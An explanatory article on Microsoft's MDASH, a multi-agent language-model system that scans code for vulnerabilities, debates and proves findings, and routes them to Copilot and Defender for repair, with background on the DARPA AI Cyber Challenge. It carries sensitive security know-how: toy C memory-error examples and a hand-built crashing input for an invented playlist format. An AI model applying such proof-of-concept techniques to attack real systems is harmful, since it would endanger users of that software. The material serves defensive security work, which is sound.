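# MDASH: Microsoft's multi-agent system for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities

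## What MDASH is and where it came from

MDASH is a Microsoft system that searches source code for security flaws, tests whether each suspected flaw is real, and helps engineers fix the real ones. The codename stands for "multi-model agentic scanning harness". An agent is a language model with a role, instructions, a set of tools and a rule for when to stop. The harness is the ordinary software that assigns the models tasks, supplies them with tools and context, and combines their results. According to *Defense at AI speed*, Microsoft's post announcing the system on 12 May 2026, more than 100 agents running on several language models work through a body of code in five stages, from a first reading to an attempt to trigger each flaw. GeekWire, a technology news site, contrasted this with Anthropic's Mythos, a single model inside an agent framework. Mythos had raised concerns earlier in the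 year over its ability to find and exploit flaws.

Microsoft's Autonomous Code Security team built MDASH. The team works with two groups of specialists who attack Windows to find its weaknesses: Microsoft Offensive Research & Security Engineering (MORSE) and Windows Attack Research and Protection (WARP). By mid-June, according to Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026), the engineers responsible for Windows, the Azure cloud platform and the company's identity systems were running MDASH alongside their existing reviews. At the launch, Microsoft said MDASH had helped researchers find 16 vulnerabilities in Windows networking and authentication code. Nearly all published figures about the system, including this one, come from Microsoft.

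Windows is hard for a language model to analyze because its source code is private, and models learn much of what they use to interpret code from public repositories. A model trained on thousands of open-source programs may still have no information about the rules specific to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, such as which part of the code must hold a lock before it touches a piece of data, or which messages from other programs the kernel should treat as untrusted. The model must infer these rules from the code it is given, or somebody must supply them.

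A mistake in one file may also do its damage in another, and each file can look reasonable when read alone. False alarms are a problem too, because every report at Microsoft goes to the people who own the code, and somebody has to examine it. A tool that sends them 500 suspected flaws, of which ten are real, mostly creates unnecessary work.

### Vulnerabilities and memory errors

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the program's owner never meant to allow. Suppose a program reserves 16 bytes of memory for a user's name, then copies in whatever name arrives over the network. A 200-byte name will overwrite whatever is stored after the reserved space. Random bytes will probably crash the program, but bytes carefully chosen by an attacker may make the machine run the attacker's instructions.

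Security engineers sort vulnerabilities by what an attacker gains. Denial of service lets an attacker crash a program, and information disclosure lets them obtain data that the program leaks. Elevation of privilege gives an ordinary user administrator rights. Remote code execution, usually the most serious, lets an attacker run code on a machine remotely.

Two kinds of memory error recur in the Windows findings. In C and C++, the languages of much low-level software, the programmer asks for memory and later hands it back. A few lines are enough to get this wrong twice:

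```c
char *name = malloc(16);  /* reserve 16 bytes */
free(name);               /* hand them back */
puts(name);               /* use-after-free */
free(name);               /* double free */
```

After the second line, another part of the program may receive the same 16 bytes. The third line still reads them, which is a use-after-free. If an attacker controls the data now stored there, the program uses the attacker's data. The fourth line frees the memory a second time. This double free can corrupt the records of which memory is in use, and attackers have well-understood ways to exploit that.

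These errors would be obvious four lines apart, but in real code they are more spread out. One flaw that Microsoft describes was in IKEEXT, the Windows service that negotiates keys for encrypted network connections. The service copied a record byte for byte, including the address of a 16-byte block of memory, so two records pointed to the same block. During cleanup, the service freed the block twice. An attacker could trigger this with two network packets and no password, but the code involved spanned six source files. The best clue was in another part of the code, where a programmer had made the same kind of copy and handled it correctly.

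That flaw is labelled CVE-2026-33824. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each disclosed flaw its own identifier. Microsoft releases most of its security fixes together on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday, and lists the CVEs they fix. GeekWire reported in May that the company was telling customers to expect bigger Patch Tuesdays as AI speeds up discovery. A long list is ambiguous evidence of how secure the software is, because it includes only the flaws that were found and fixed, not those that remain.

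### How people look for flaws

Static analysis means examining code without running it. A simple static tool might flag every place where a program copies text without checking its length. Such tools are fast and cheap to run, and they can cover code that a test run would seldom reach. But a line they flag may be harmless in practice, as the security researcher Taesoo Kim explains in Microsoft's *From research to reality*. For example, an earlier function might reject every name longer than 16 bytes, so the unchecked copy never receives a long one. Much of the effort in MDASH goes into two questions Kim raises. The first is reachability, or whether input that an attacker controls can reach the flawed code. The second is whether the attacker can also create the conditions that the flaw needs.

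Fuzzing instead involves running the program on a large number of generated inputs and watching for crashes. To fuzz a picture viewer, one might take a valid image, alter a few bytes, open it, and repeat this several million times. A crash is hard evidence that something is wrong. But most altered images fail the viewer's first format check and never reach the deeper code, and fuzzing may miss a flaw that depends on an exact sequence of valid messages.

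Many memory errors cause no crash. For example, when a program reads freed memory, the old data is often still there, so the program keeps running. To catch these errors, testers build a sanitizer into a test version of the program. The sanitizer tracks which memory is in use and reports an illegal access when it happens. MDASH uses AddressSanitizer (ASan) for C and C++ code.

A proof of concept is an input that triggers a flaw in a program. Kim's example is a PDF file that crashes the PDF viewer. Anyone who doubts the report can check it by opening the file. Kim notes that a crash shows the flaw exists, but not that an attacker could take control of the program. Showing that would require a working exploit, and his group is now trying to automate that step as well.

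Two more terms, recall and false positives, describe how well a tool finds flaws. Suppose a program contains 20 flaws, and a tool reports 25 suspected ones, of which 15 are real. The tool's recall, the share of the real flaws that it found, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The other ten reports are false positives. Neither number means much alone, since a tool that flagged every line in the program would have perfect recall and be useless. Measuring recall also requires knowing the true number of flaws. There is at least a list to check against for a program with planted flaws, or for an old version whose flaws have since been found, but there is no such list for the current version of Windows.

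### The AI Cyber Challenge

Much of the thinking behind MDASH comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Competitors had to build a "cyber reasoning system", a program that finds flaws in open-source software and writes patches for them without human help. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated credits for their models. Microsoft gave the semifinal teams Azure credits and lent its experts to the organisers.

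In the final, whose results came out on 8 August 2025, seven systems analysed 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that together they found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted, and patched 43. That is 86% and 68% of the total, up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

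Team Atlanta won. Its members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH. The team says it scored about as many points as the second and third teams combined.

Team Atlanta won $6 million over two rounds of the competition. It received $2 million as one of the seven semifinal winners named by DARPA (2024), and $4 million for first place in the final. DARPA lists $3 million for second place and $1.5 million for third, which brings the final's prizes to the $8.5 million that DARPA (2025) had announced. Microsoft's launch post calls Team Atlanta the winner of the "$29.5 million" challenge, but that figure describes the competition as a whole. The team gave $2 million of its winnings to a Georgia Tech laboratory to continue the research.

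The effort behind the win was large. Kim, who was on the team, told Microsoft's interviewer that it spent more than 100 billion tokens on a single OpenAI model during the competition, and it used other models too. (A token is the unit in which language models read and write text, typically a short word or a piece of a longer one.)

The design of Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, reflects what the team learned from that spending. Atlantis was really several systems, which separate groups built on deliberately different principles so that if one failed, the others would keep working. One relied heavily on language models and didn't modify the target program when building it. Another used the models less and modified the program extensively to steer a fuzzer through it. The team had reason to worry about failure. Hours before the deadline, it discovered that a line of its code, meant to skip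 any file with "fuzz" in its path, could have skipped whole projects, because the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in some project names.

The team also found that several specialised agents were easier to build than one agent that was good at everything. Small models such as GPT-4o-mini often beat larger ones on its tasks. The team concluded that running many agents side by side helps only when there is a reliable way to tell which of them is right. It used crashes or sanitizer reports to confirm flaws, and tested patches by running the crashing input again on the repaired program.

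Theori, the third-placed team, was more willing to do without such checks and produced three correct patches by static analysis alone. The scoring rule multiplied a team's points by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the team's accuracy. Team Atlanta's accuracy of 91.27% gave a multiplier of 0.9999. Theori's accuracy was 44.44%, or five wrong submissions for every four right ones, but its multiplier was still 0.9044, so it lost less than a tenth of its points. A Microsoft engineer who had to read the wrong submissions would probably judge them more harshly. The competition's code was also open source, so the models may well have been trained on some of it. Success in the competition was a good reason to try the approach on Windows, but it could not show how well the approach would work there.

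### The move to Microsoft

Kim, a professor at Georgia Tech, joined Microsoft with several teammates around the beginning of 2026. He told Microsoft's interviewer that he was drawn by the amount of code at the company and on GitHub, the code-hosting site it owns. Several former members of Team Atlanta now work in the Autonomous Code Security team. Kim leads a newer research group, FORGE Labs, short for Frontier Offensive Research & Generative Exploitation. MDASH began as an internal project that Microsoft's developers could start from their own laptops. Kim says the competition influenced everything the group has done at Microsoft.

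Its public history is short:

- 12 May 2026: Microsoft announced MDASH. Its own security engineers were already using the system, and a small set of customers was testing it in a private preview.
- 2 June: Microsoft (2026) opened an expanded preview to eligible organisations and connected MDASH to Microsoft Defender, its family of security products.
- 17 June: Microsoft published *Beyond the benchmark*, a progress post that covers the rebuilt system and an analysis of the cases it still missed.
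- 9 July: Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft is using AI to find Windows vulnerabilities before attackers do*, reported that the company was deploying MDASH across Windows and would ship denser security updates.
- 27 July: Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, announced a small in-house model designed to handle up to 90% of the system's tasks.
- 13 August: Suleyman and Gallot added a clarification to that announcement, explaining that its headline score on CyberGym, a public benchmark of known vulnerabilities, counted a crash of any kind, and setting out two stricter ways of counting.
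- 8 September: Phillips (2026), in *Codename MDASH comes to Azure Government*, announced a preview on Microsoft's cloud for US public bodies. MeriTalk reported that it was open to select government customers and authorised partners.
- 7 October: Kim (2026), in *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research*, wrote about extending FORGE Labs' research from Windows to the kernel of Linux, the open-source operating system.

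## How the agents divide the work

MDASH has five stages, which Microsoft's launch post calls prepare, scan, validate, dedupe and prove. Each stage after the first works on the previous stage's output.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The source code and its history of changes | Indexes, a map of which functions call which others, and an account of where an attacker could get in |
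| Scan | The maps, and the stretches of code most worth examining | Suspected flaws, each with a location, a hypothesis and evidence |
| Validate | Suspected flaws | Those that survived an argument, with a level of confidence |
| Dedupe | Surviving findings, sometimes several per flaw | One finding per flaw |
| Prove | One finding per flaw | For many of them, an input that triggers the flaw |

Each stage of MDASH has its own agents because looking for a flaw, challenging a report of one, and building an input that crashes the program are different jobs.

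An invented example will help to show what happens at each stage. Imagine a small program that opens playlist files in a made-up format. Every file begins with the letters TUNE, followed by a version number. In version 2 files, the next byte gives the length of the playlist's title, and the title comes after it. This function reads the title:

```c
void read_title(FILE *f) {
    char title[32];                    /* room for 32 bytes */
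    unsigned char length = fgetc(f);   /* 0 to 255, from the file */
    fread(title, 1, length, f);        /* no check against 32 */
    /* ... display the title ... */
}
```

One byte can hold any number up to 255, and the function copies as many bytes as the file specifies. A 200-byte title will therefore overwrite 168 bytes of memory past the end of the 32-byte array. Anyone who knows C would spot this in a four-line function, but in a real program those lines might be among several hundred thousand others.

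### Mapping the code

In the prepare stage, MDASH reads the source code and builds indexes of it, so that later agents can look up where the program defines a function or uses a variable. The indexes take account of the programming language, so they can pick out the variable "title" in the playlist program, while a plain text search would also return comments and menu labels containing the word.

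MDASH also uses a call graph, a map of which functions call which. To check whether an attacker can reach `read_title`, an agent can start at that function and trace its callers back to where the program opens a file.

Language models are a poor choice for mapping the calls in a program. Kim told Microsoft's interviewer that a model has to read all the source code to work out the calls, which is extremely expensive, while conventional analysis tools do it quickly and cheaply. The same goes for data flow, or tracing where a value ends up. One such tool, GitHub's CodeQL, turns a program into a database that people can query, for example to find every path from a file to a memory copy. MDASH gives its agents the analysis results as a database and a tool, and the agents decide when to consult them.

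Conventional tools have trouble with call graphs too, because C programs often choose a function while they are running. The playlist program might keep a table of reading functions, one for each version of the format, and call the right one like this:

```c
readers[version](file);
```

That line doesn't contain the name `read_title`, so a tool has to work out what the table can contain. If the tool fails, `read_title` looks like code that nothing calls, and a later agent may dismiss a real flaw as unreachable. Microsoft's June progress post lists a more reliable call graph among the changes since the launch, but doesn't explain what the team changed.

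MDASH finishes this stage by describing the attack surface, meaning all the places where an outsider's data can enter the program, and writing a threat model, an account of who might attack the program and how. It draws these partly from past commits, the recorded changes to the code. For example, a commit that added a length check to the function that reads artists' names from a playlist would show that the maintainers treat playlist files as untrusted, and that the program has had this kind of mistake before.

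Two of the June changes affect what goes on the map. MDASH now separates the code under audit from the code that provides context, based on each piece's role rather than its origin. This probably matters most for projects that contain copies of other people's libraries. If the playlist program included someone else's code for reading cover pictures, that code would still handle untrusted data every time a user opened a file.

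MDASH also became better at recognising entry points defined by a program's maintainers. Many projects come with fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed generated inputs to one chosen function. A fuzz harness may sit outside the main body of code, but it marks a function that the maintainers expect to receive hostile input. This change should help most with open-source projects that people already fuzz. CyberGym contains only such projects, so a gain there may not fully carry over to other software.

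Mistakes in the prepare stage are hard to notice. If the map leaves out the file that contains `read_title`, no agent examines that file, and its flaw is missing from the final list. Microsoft says the gains from its June rebuild came mostly from this stage and the next one.

### Searching for flaws

The agents in the scan stage, called auditors, read stretches of code and produce candidate findings. In a good finding for the playlist program, the auditor would cite the line with the copy and explain that a long title will overwrite memory because the length comes from the file and the program never compares it with 32.

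Most auditors look for only one kind of flaw because, as Kim explained, a coding agent told simply to find bugs finds them slowly. It hasn't been told which kinds the person cares about, so it spends much of its effort working out what should count as a bug. Kim gets better results by describing one past vulnerability and asking for others like it.

Kim says that putting 100 such requests into one prompt gives the model too much "cognitive load". A language model bases its answer on everything in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. With all 100 requests in that window, a model examining `read_title` would also be considering whether the function needs a lock or whether the user has permission to open the file. In Kim's experience, models given such a prompt get distracted, go back and forth over whether something is really a bug, and end up missing it.

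Team Atlanta had come to a similar view during DARPA's competition. But this view is based on practical experience, and neither the launch post nor the June post tests it by comparing how the same model performs with one broad prompt and with many narrow ones.

The team builds its specialised agents from past CVEs and the patches that fixed them. A patch is useful because it shows the wrong code and the right code together. The patch for the artists' names might have added a single line:

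```c
if (length > 32) return;
```

An agent built from it would look for any length that comes from outside the program and is used in a copy without such a comparison. The team also looks for flaws in real software that the existing agents miss, and uses a research agent to create new specialist agents to find them. Kim says the team can add an agent without changing the rest of the system.

Because the specialists are derived from reported flaws, none is designed for a kind of flaw that nobody has reported. MDASH therefore also runs a general model all the time. Kim says it catches more than half of all the bugs, though these are mostly shallow or in the weakest parts of the code.

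The specialists find the remaining bugs, which Kim says the system would otherwise miss, and a deep flaw in a network service may matter more than a dozen shallow ones. He did not say which programs the figure covers, or whether it counts only bugs that the later stages confirmed. The general model's success with shallow bugs also does not make it much of a safeguard against unfamiliar kinds of deep flaws.

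Specialists are meant to catch flaws like the double free in the IKEEXT service. According to the launch post, Microsoft designed its auditors to detect when a program handles the same operation correctly in one place and wrongly in another. In the playlist program, an auditor could compare `read_title` with the function for artists' names and find that only one has a check.

Auditors work independently, and each tries to report as many flaws as it can. This makes sense because later stages can discard false alarms but can't recover a flaw that nobody reported. However, it gets expensive, since 100 agents each examining 1,000 files would require 100,000 readings.

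Since June, a routing step has reduced that number by leaving out agents that are clearly irrelevant to the code. The playlist program does only one thing at a time, so it does not need an agent that looks for race conditions, which are errors that arise when two parts of a program use the same data at once. Microsoft says the router saves computation and maintains coverage, but the June post gives no figures for either. The router could also leave out an agent that is needed. If the library for cover pictures does its work in the background, for example, the program can have race conditions, and leaving out the agent would hide all of them.

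An auditor can also find the right flaw but describe it badly. For example, "This might overflow if a caller allows long titles" is true of `read_title`, but the next stage still has to work out whether any caller allows them.

### The debate

In the validate stage, a second group of agents debates whether each finding is reachable and whether an attacker could exploit it.

Kim traces the idea to his team's experience of reporting bugs. He told Microsoft's interviewer that developers often respond at first by saying the behaviour is intended and documented, even when the program has crashed. So the team wrote a persona of a defensive software developer, which is a set of instructions that makes a model respond like one. Another persona, an exploit writer, argues that the flaw has security consequences and is worth fixing.

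For the playlist program, the developer might argue that the documentation limits titles to 32 characters and that the program's own playlist editor enforces the limit. The exploit writer answers that an attacker can write the file by hand without using the editor. The call graph shows that the program checks only the letters TUNE and the version number between opening the file and calling `read_title`, so the finding stands.

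Suppose an auditor also reports the function that reads comments, which contains the same unchecked copy and, read alone, looks just as dangerous. This time there is a better defence, because the only function that calls it first rejects any file with a comment longer than 32 bytes. The exploit writer can find no way around that check, so the finding should be dismissed.

The personas may disagree. Kim accepted the interviewer's description of the process as a majority vote, and said that without a consensus the system treats a finding as less severe or less certain. A doubtful finding can stay in the pipeline, marked as doubtful, and later stages then put more effort into checking it. The extra checking is worthwhile because running the program can settle a disagreement that further debate between language models might not.

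But the validate stage can also reject a finding outright. Microsoft analysed the benchmark cases that MDASH had missed and found that some were real flaws this stage had dismissed as false positives. Neither Kim nor the June post specifies how one-sided the argument must be for the stage to reject a finding. This threshold matters because a stricter one passes fewer false alarms to later stages but rejects more real flaws.

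### Why the agents run on different models

MDASH runs on a panel of models that its operators can configure. In the setup described in the launch post, a leading model does the hardest reasoning, distilled models (smaller ones trained to imitate larger ones) serve as cheap debaters for bulk work, and a second leading model provides an independent check. In a Microsoft experiment in June, four OpenAI models handled the first three stages, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 built the proofs. In July, Microsoft gave most of the work to a small model of its own.

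Price is one reason for the mixture. Another is that, according to the launch post, a finding becomes more credible when a debater tries to refute it and can't. How much more credible depends on how often the debater fails to refute false alarms.

Suppose auditors produce 100 findings, of which 20 are real, and a debater fails to refute 90% of the real ones and 30% of the false alarms. That leaves 18 real findings and 24 false ones, so the chance that a surviving finding is real rises from 20% to 18/42, or about 43%.

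If the debater runs on the same model as the auditor, it may well repeat the auditor's mistakes. If it now fails to refute 80% of the false alarms, 18 real findings and 64 false ones survive, and the chance that any one of them is real is 18/82, or about 22%. The debate then costs money but provides almost no evidence about which findings are real. A different model is more likely to make different mistakes, although models from different companies are trained on much of the same public code and probably share some blind spots.

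The panel also makes it easier to replace a model. Microsoft says that its engineers can test a new model against the current panel by changing one setting, and that customers keep their settings, plugins and scope files, which define the code to examine. The choice of model still matters. Although Microsoft concludes in its launch post that "the harness does the work, and the model is one input", newer models wrote more precise findings in its own June experiments.

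### Removing duplicates

The auditors work independently, so several may report the same flaw in different words. One agent might point to the copy in `read_title`, another to the size of the array, and the general model to a possible crash when the program opens a playlist. Comparing the text of the three reports might not show that they describe the same flaw.

The launch post mentions grouping findings by patch as one method for the dedupe stage. Presumably, two findings count as one if the same fix would resolve both. A single line of code that compares the length with 32 would resolve all three reports about the title.

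When this stage misses a duplicate, MDASH tries to prove the same flaw twice, and someone at Microsoft may read about it twice. Merging reports of two different flaws is worse. Suppose the function for album names lacks a length check, as `read_title` does. The two reports would be nearly identical, but the flaws need separate fixes. If MDASH merged the reports, an engineer might repair `read_title`, close the report and leave the other flaw in the program.

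### Triggering the flaw

Before the prove stage, the evidence for a finding consists of arguments about the source code. In the prove stage, an agent builds an input, runs the program on it and checks whether the conditions for the flaw arise. For C and C++ code, it runs a version compiled with AddressSanitizer.

A file that proves the playlist flaw could begin like this, with each byte written as a two-digit hexadecimal number:

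```
54 55 4E 45   the letters TUNE
02            version 2
C8            title length: 200
41 41 41 ...  the letter A, 200 times
```

AddressSanitizer should report that the program wrote past the end of the array in `read_title`. A crash in another function would be evidence of a different flaw.

Microsoft's June post describes three strategies that agents used to find such inputs. One is to work out from the code what each byte must be. This is easy for the playlist program and produces the file above.

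An agent can also use fuzzing. For example, a fuzzer could take a valid version 2 playlist of 1,000 bytes and set one randomly chosen byte to a random value. Only the length byte matters, and 223 of its 256 possible values are above 32, so about one altered file in 1,150 will trigger the flaw. A fuzzer could try that many very quickly. If the flaw required four particular bytes to have exact values at once, random changes would almost never produce them.

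The remaining strategy is to modify the program so that it outputs a value related to the flaw, then use that value to guide the search. For the playlist, an agent could have the program print `length` after every run, keep the file that gave the highest number, alter it, and repeat until the number passed 32. This is unnecessary for a title, but it's more useful for an audio format in which a long calculation produces the dangerous value, because the agent can increase the value without understanding the whole calculation.

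About two thirds of the missed benchmark cases in Microsoft's analysis failed at this stage. Some file formats are very hard to construct by any of these methods, and sometimes the agent could not build the program in the time available. A failure to prove a flaw is therefore weak evidence that the flaw isn't there, since the agent may not have found the right input.

Some flaws don't cause a crash. For example, a program that fails to check whether a user may read a file runs normally but shows the file to the wrong person. According to the launch post, MDASH builds triggering inputs "where the bug class admits it". Two of the 16 Windows flaws announced that day were ways around a security feature, which need not crash anything. For such flaws, the debate may be the main evidence, so an engineer who receives a report from MDASH ought to know whether it includes a proof.

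A proven flaw may not endanger a company that doesn't use the affected feature or keeps the affected machine off the internet. MDASH works from source code, so it can't determine whether a particular company is at risk. Kim said that Project Perception, another Microsoft security system, can use information about a company's network to check whether a flaw found by MDASH exists in the software as the company has deployed it.

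### Plugins

A plugin supplies knowledge that the models lack. The launch post's main example concerns CLFS, the Common Log File System, which Windows programs use to keep logs. Its driver, `clfs.sys`, runs in the kernel and reads log files, so an attacker might try to exploit it with a doctored log. Building such a log is difficult because the driver checks the file's blocks in a set order, and a mistake in any block can end the attempt before the driver reaches the flawed code.

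Microsoft wrote a CLFS plugin for the prove stage that describes the layout of a log on disk, the sequence of checks, and the states the driver passes through. To test a finding, an agent can use the plugin to build a log that passes the checks and reaches the suspect line. Before the plugin, many CLFS findings stopped looking interesting once someone tried to build the log file. Microsoft partly credits the plugin for MDASH's 96% recall in a test on old CLFS flaws.

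The playlist format could have caused a similar problem on a smaller scale. If every file ended with a checksum, a number calculated from all the other bytes, and the program refused any file with a wrong checksum, almost every altered playlist would fail immediately. A plugin for the format would recalculate the checksum each time, so the agent could concentrate on the title.

Other plugins can add the Windows kernel's internal rules, such as those for the packets that carry requests to drivers. The Windows team also connected its own code analysis database. All this depends on experts on the component having time to write down what they know. The CLFS result is therefore weak evidence of how MDASH would do on an equally intricate component that has no plugin.

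### What customers get

It is less clear how much of this outside customers receive. The launch post lists "proving agents" among what customers keep when the models change, which suggests that customers can build their own proofs. Later descriptions emphasize validation. Microsoft (2026), in a summary of new security features at the end of June, gives an example in which a customer scans a complex application and MDASH identifies and validates a previously unnoticed vulnerability, then passes it to Microsoft Defender and the customer's engineering pipeline for repair. Phillips presents the September preview for government agencies as a way to "find, validate, and prioritize" vulnerabilities, and MeriTalk describes a scanner within Defender that determines whether suspected flaws are reachable.

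"Validate" might refer to the debate alone, or to the debate and a proof together. The difference would matter to a customer because a debate gives the code's owners an argument they still need to assess, while a proof gives them a file they can run.

### Flaws that the agents find hard

In the same mid-2026 interview, Kim named two kinds of flaw that were still difficult for systems like MDASH. One was side channels, in which a program leaks a secret through a by-product of its work, such as the time it takes. For example, a program might compare a password guess with the correct password one letter at a time and stop at the first mistake. A guess with the right first letter then takes very slightly longer to fail, so an attacker who times many guesses can work out the password letter by letter.

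The comparison always gives the right answer, so an auditor looking for a logic error will find none. Kim said that an agent has to reason about how the code performs as well as how it works. The timing also depends on the compiler and the processor, neither of which appears in the source code. AddressSanitizer won't catch the problem either, because the program never accesses memory it shouldn't.

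The other kind was a departure from a formal specification. The playlist format's specification might require a program to ask the user before following a web link in a playlist. If the program follows every link without asking, each function still works as its programmer intended, and only someone who reads the specification alongside the code can see the flaw. Kim said that models were not good at finding such flaws because they had to handle the very formal wording of a specification and the much looser structure of source code at the same time. This is a serious gap for networking software, which has to follow long public specifications.

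Kim was talking about the models of the time, and better ones may have less trouble. But a better model would still need to be given the right specification, and the prove stage would need a way to show that a program had broken a rule even if it didn't crash.

According to the June post, MDASH handles ordinary C and C++ well but does not fully support code produced by lex and yacc, two tools that generate parts of a program from a description of its input format. Many Windows device drivers come without source code, so the prepare stage has nothing to index. Kim's group is studying whether a system like MDASH could work on the compiled form of such programs.

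## From a confirmed flaw to a fix

After the prove stage, the owners of the playlist program have a file that crashes the program and a report about `read_title`. Somebody still has to change the code, and users remain exposed until they install the fixed version.

### Who writes the patch

Microsoft's accounts of MDASH's role in fixing flaws are not entirely consistent. Kim told Microsoft's interviewer that MDASH finds vulnerabilities in a repository and proposes fixes, and the launch post calls it a "discovery and remediation system". But the same passage of the post describes a pipeline that turns a code base into "validated, proven findings", and none of its five stages produces a patch. In mid-June, Microsoft still listed the ability to triage and fix flaws at scale among its goals.

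The division between finding and fixing flaws is clearer for customers. MDASH finds the flaws and determines which ones an attacker could exploit, and two GitHub products help with the repair. Copilot Autofix drafts a change in response to an alert, while developers can assign a repair to the Copilot cloud agent, a coding agent. Microsoft says developers can use the two products to generate, assign and validate fixes.

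The quality of a customer's patch probably depends on Copilot at least as much as on MDASH, but MDASH can make the patch easier for Copilot to write. A report that cites the line with the copy, explains the missing comparison and includes a 200-byte title is a much better starting point than a warning that something in the file might overflow.

As Endicott reported in July, Microsoft also uses AI to draft fixes for Windows and help validate them, but AI has not replaced the engineers.

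*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a recent pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one finding in 20 became a report. Some of the rest may have been duplicates or too minor to report rather than false alarms, but a maintainer who received the raw list would have had to sort through all of it before fixing anything.

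### Where the finding goes

MDASH sends its findings to tools that developers and security staff already use. On GitHub, a validated finding appears as a code scanning alert in the repository's security tab, or next to the relevant lines of a pull request (a proposed change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the program). If someone proposed a new version of `read_title` that still lacked the length check, the alert could appear beside the line that does the copying.

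Azure DevOps is Microsoft's other set of tools for storing code, assigning tasks and building software. A finding can open a work item there, which is a task with an owner. It can also block the build, so the team can't produce a new version until somebody deals with the flaw.

If a team's gate stops the build for every doubtful finding, its developers will probably switch the gate off within a month. It would make more sense to block the build only for flaws with a working proof and to open work items for the others.

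Azure DevOps also has its own AI repair tool, which Jiang (2026) announced in October in *Introducing Agentic Autofix for code and dependencies*. Dependencies are the outside libraries that a program uses, like the one for cover pictures in the playlist program. Jiang argues for using an agent because knowing where a flaw is isn't enough to fix it, as the change also has to follow the team's coding standards and work with the rest of the code.

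Security staff see the same findings in Microsoft Defender, alongside information about current attacks. They may never open the source code, but they often decide which problems the company deals with first.

All of these tools handle a finding through the same process as an ordinary code change, and human approval comes mainly at the merge. Copilot can write the patch and open the pull request, but a developer decides whether to merge it into the program.

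Kim told Microsoft's interviewer that the company's Windows developers had started to build MDASH into the automated process that compiles and tests their code. For certain releases, he said, developers get the equivalent of an automated attack on their code before the software ships.

### Deciding what to fix first

A large company may have hundreds of open findings. Defender helps rank them by adding what Microsoft calls production signals, such as whether the flawed program is exposed to the internet and how sensitive its data is.

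Defender first has to identify which source code a running program came from. GitHub's *Code-to-cloud risk visibility with Microsoft Defender for Cloud is now generally available* (2026) explains that Defender for Cloud matches container images to the GitHub repositories that built them. A container image packages a program with the files it needs to run.

Suppose a company uses the playlist code in a public website where anyone can upload a playlist and in an internal tool used by three people in marketing. Both have the same flaw, and MDASH produces the same report for each. The company should repair the website first because any stranger can attack it. The choice would be harder if the internal tool ran on the same machine as the payroll records, so it also helps to have a signal for sensitive data.

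This works best for software that a company runs in its own cloud. If the playlist program is an app on other people's laptops, Defender has no containers to match, so the developers have to judge how dangerous the flaw is from the flaw alone.

Some organisations also have to choose which code to scan. According to MeriTalk, US government agencies have more code that needs close review than they can currently scan, so they start with the software that matters most to their missions. If a program is never scanned, its flaws will not appear in any ranking.

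### What makes a patch correct

A correct patch stops the triggering input from working, keeps the program's proper behaviour and removes the cause of the flaw. It is easy to write one that does only part of this. Here are four possible changes to `read_title`:

| Change | The 200-byte title | Ordinary titles | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a length of exactly 200 | No overflow | Work | A 201-byte title still overflows |
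| Never read the title | No overflow | Disappear | The program has lost a feature |
| Copy only the first 32 bytes | No overflow | Work | The program reads the other 168 bytes as the next item in the file |
| Skip any title longer than 32 bytes | No overflow | Work | Long titles don't appear |

Running the original file again would not distinguish between these four changes, because they all stop it from causing an overflow. The program's existing tests should catch the change that never reads the title, since every ordinary playlist would lose its title. They would catch the shortened copy only if they included a playlist with a long title.

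Fuzzing the patched program would quickly show that rejecting only a length of 200 doesn't fix the flaw, because 222 of the 256 possible lengths still cause an overflow. A reviewer who read the patch would also spot this at once.

The last change in the table is the best of the four. In C, it needs a few lines before the copy:

```c
if (length > sizeof title) {
    fseek(f, length, SEEK_CUR);   /* skip the title */
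    return;
}
```

Even this patch could remove the title from a playlist that seemed to work before. A 40-byte title, for example, might have overflowed the array by eight bytes without overwriting anything important. The maintainer might prefer to enlarge the array to 255 bytes, which is enough for any title the format allows. But if another function then copies the title into its own 32-byte array, the overflow will happen there instead, so whoever chooses the fix has to know how the rest of the program uses titles.

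A patch can stop an error without removing its cause. In the IKEEXT service, two records shared one block of memory, and the service freed it twice. Removing one of the two calls that free the block would stop the double free, but the records would still share the block. After the service freed it for one record, the other would still contain the address of freed memory, and any later use of that address would be a use-after-free. Giving each record its own copy of the block would remove the cause of both errors.

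### Testing patches with exploits

Kim wants to add a further test. If his team manages to automate exploit writing, the system could run each exploit against the patched program and check that the exploit fails. In his mid-2026 interview with Microsoft, Kim said this would be a very objective way to measure whether a generated patch is valid. His team was still working on it then, as a step toward fully automated repair.

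An exploit would be especially useful for flaws that don't cause a crash. If a program shows a file to the wrong user, AddressSanitizer won't detect the flaw, but a tester can check the repair by rerunning an exploit that fetches the file.

A patch might stop an exploit without fixing the memory error behind it. Exploits often depend on exactly where the program keeps its data, and almost any change to a function can move that data. Running the original crashing input with AddressSanitizer is a test that depends less on memory layout. It would be sensible to run both the exploit and the crashing input, along with the ordinary tests and some fuzzing.

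### How often AI-written patches work

Microsoft has not published a success rate for patches to the flaws MDASH finds. Its June analysis of the benchmark covers finding and triggering flaws but not repairing them, so a high score does not measure how often a patch would pass review.

Microsoft reported in material for the public preview of the link between Defender and GitHub that Copilot Autofix suggestions had fixed 50% of alerts within the pull request and cut the average time to a fix by 70%. It also reported that developers had fixed 68% of alerts through security campaigns, in which a security team asks the owners of several repositories to work through a chosen set of alerts.

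These numbers are encouraging, but they may not carry over to MDASH. A pull request alert often concerns code that somebody has just written and still remembers. Many such alerts can also be fixed in one place with a standard change, while the IKEEXT flaw involved six files. And a scanner may stop flagging a line even though the cause remains, so a fixed alert doesn't guarantee a correct patch.

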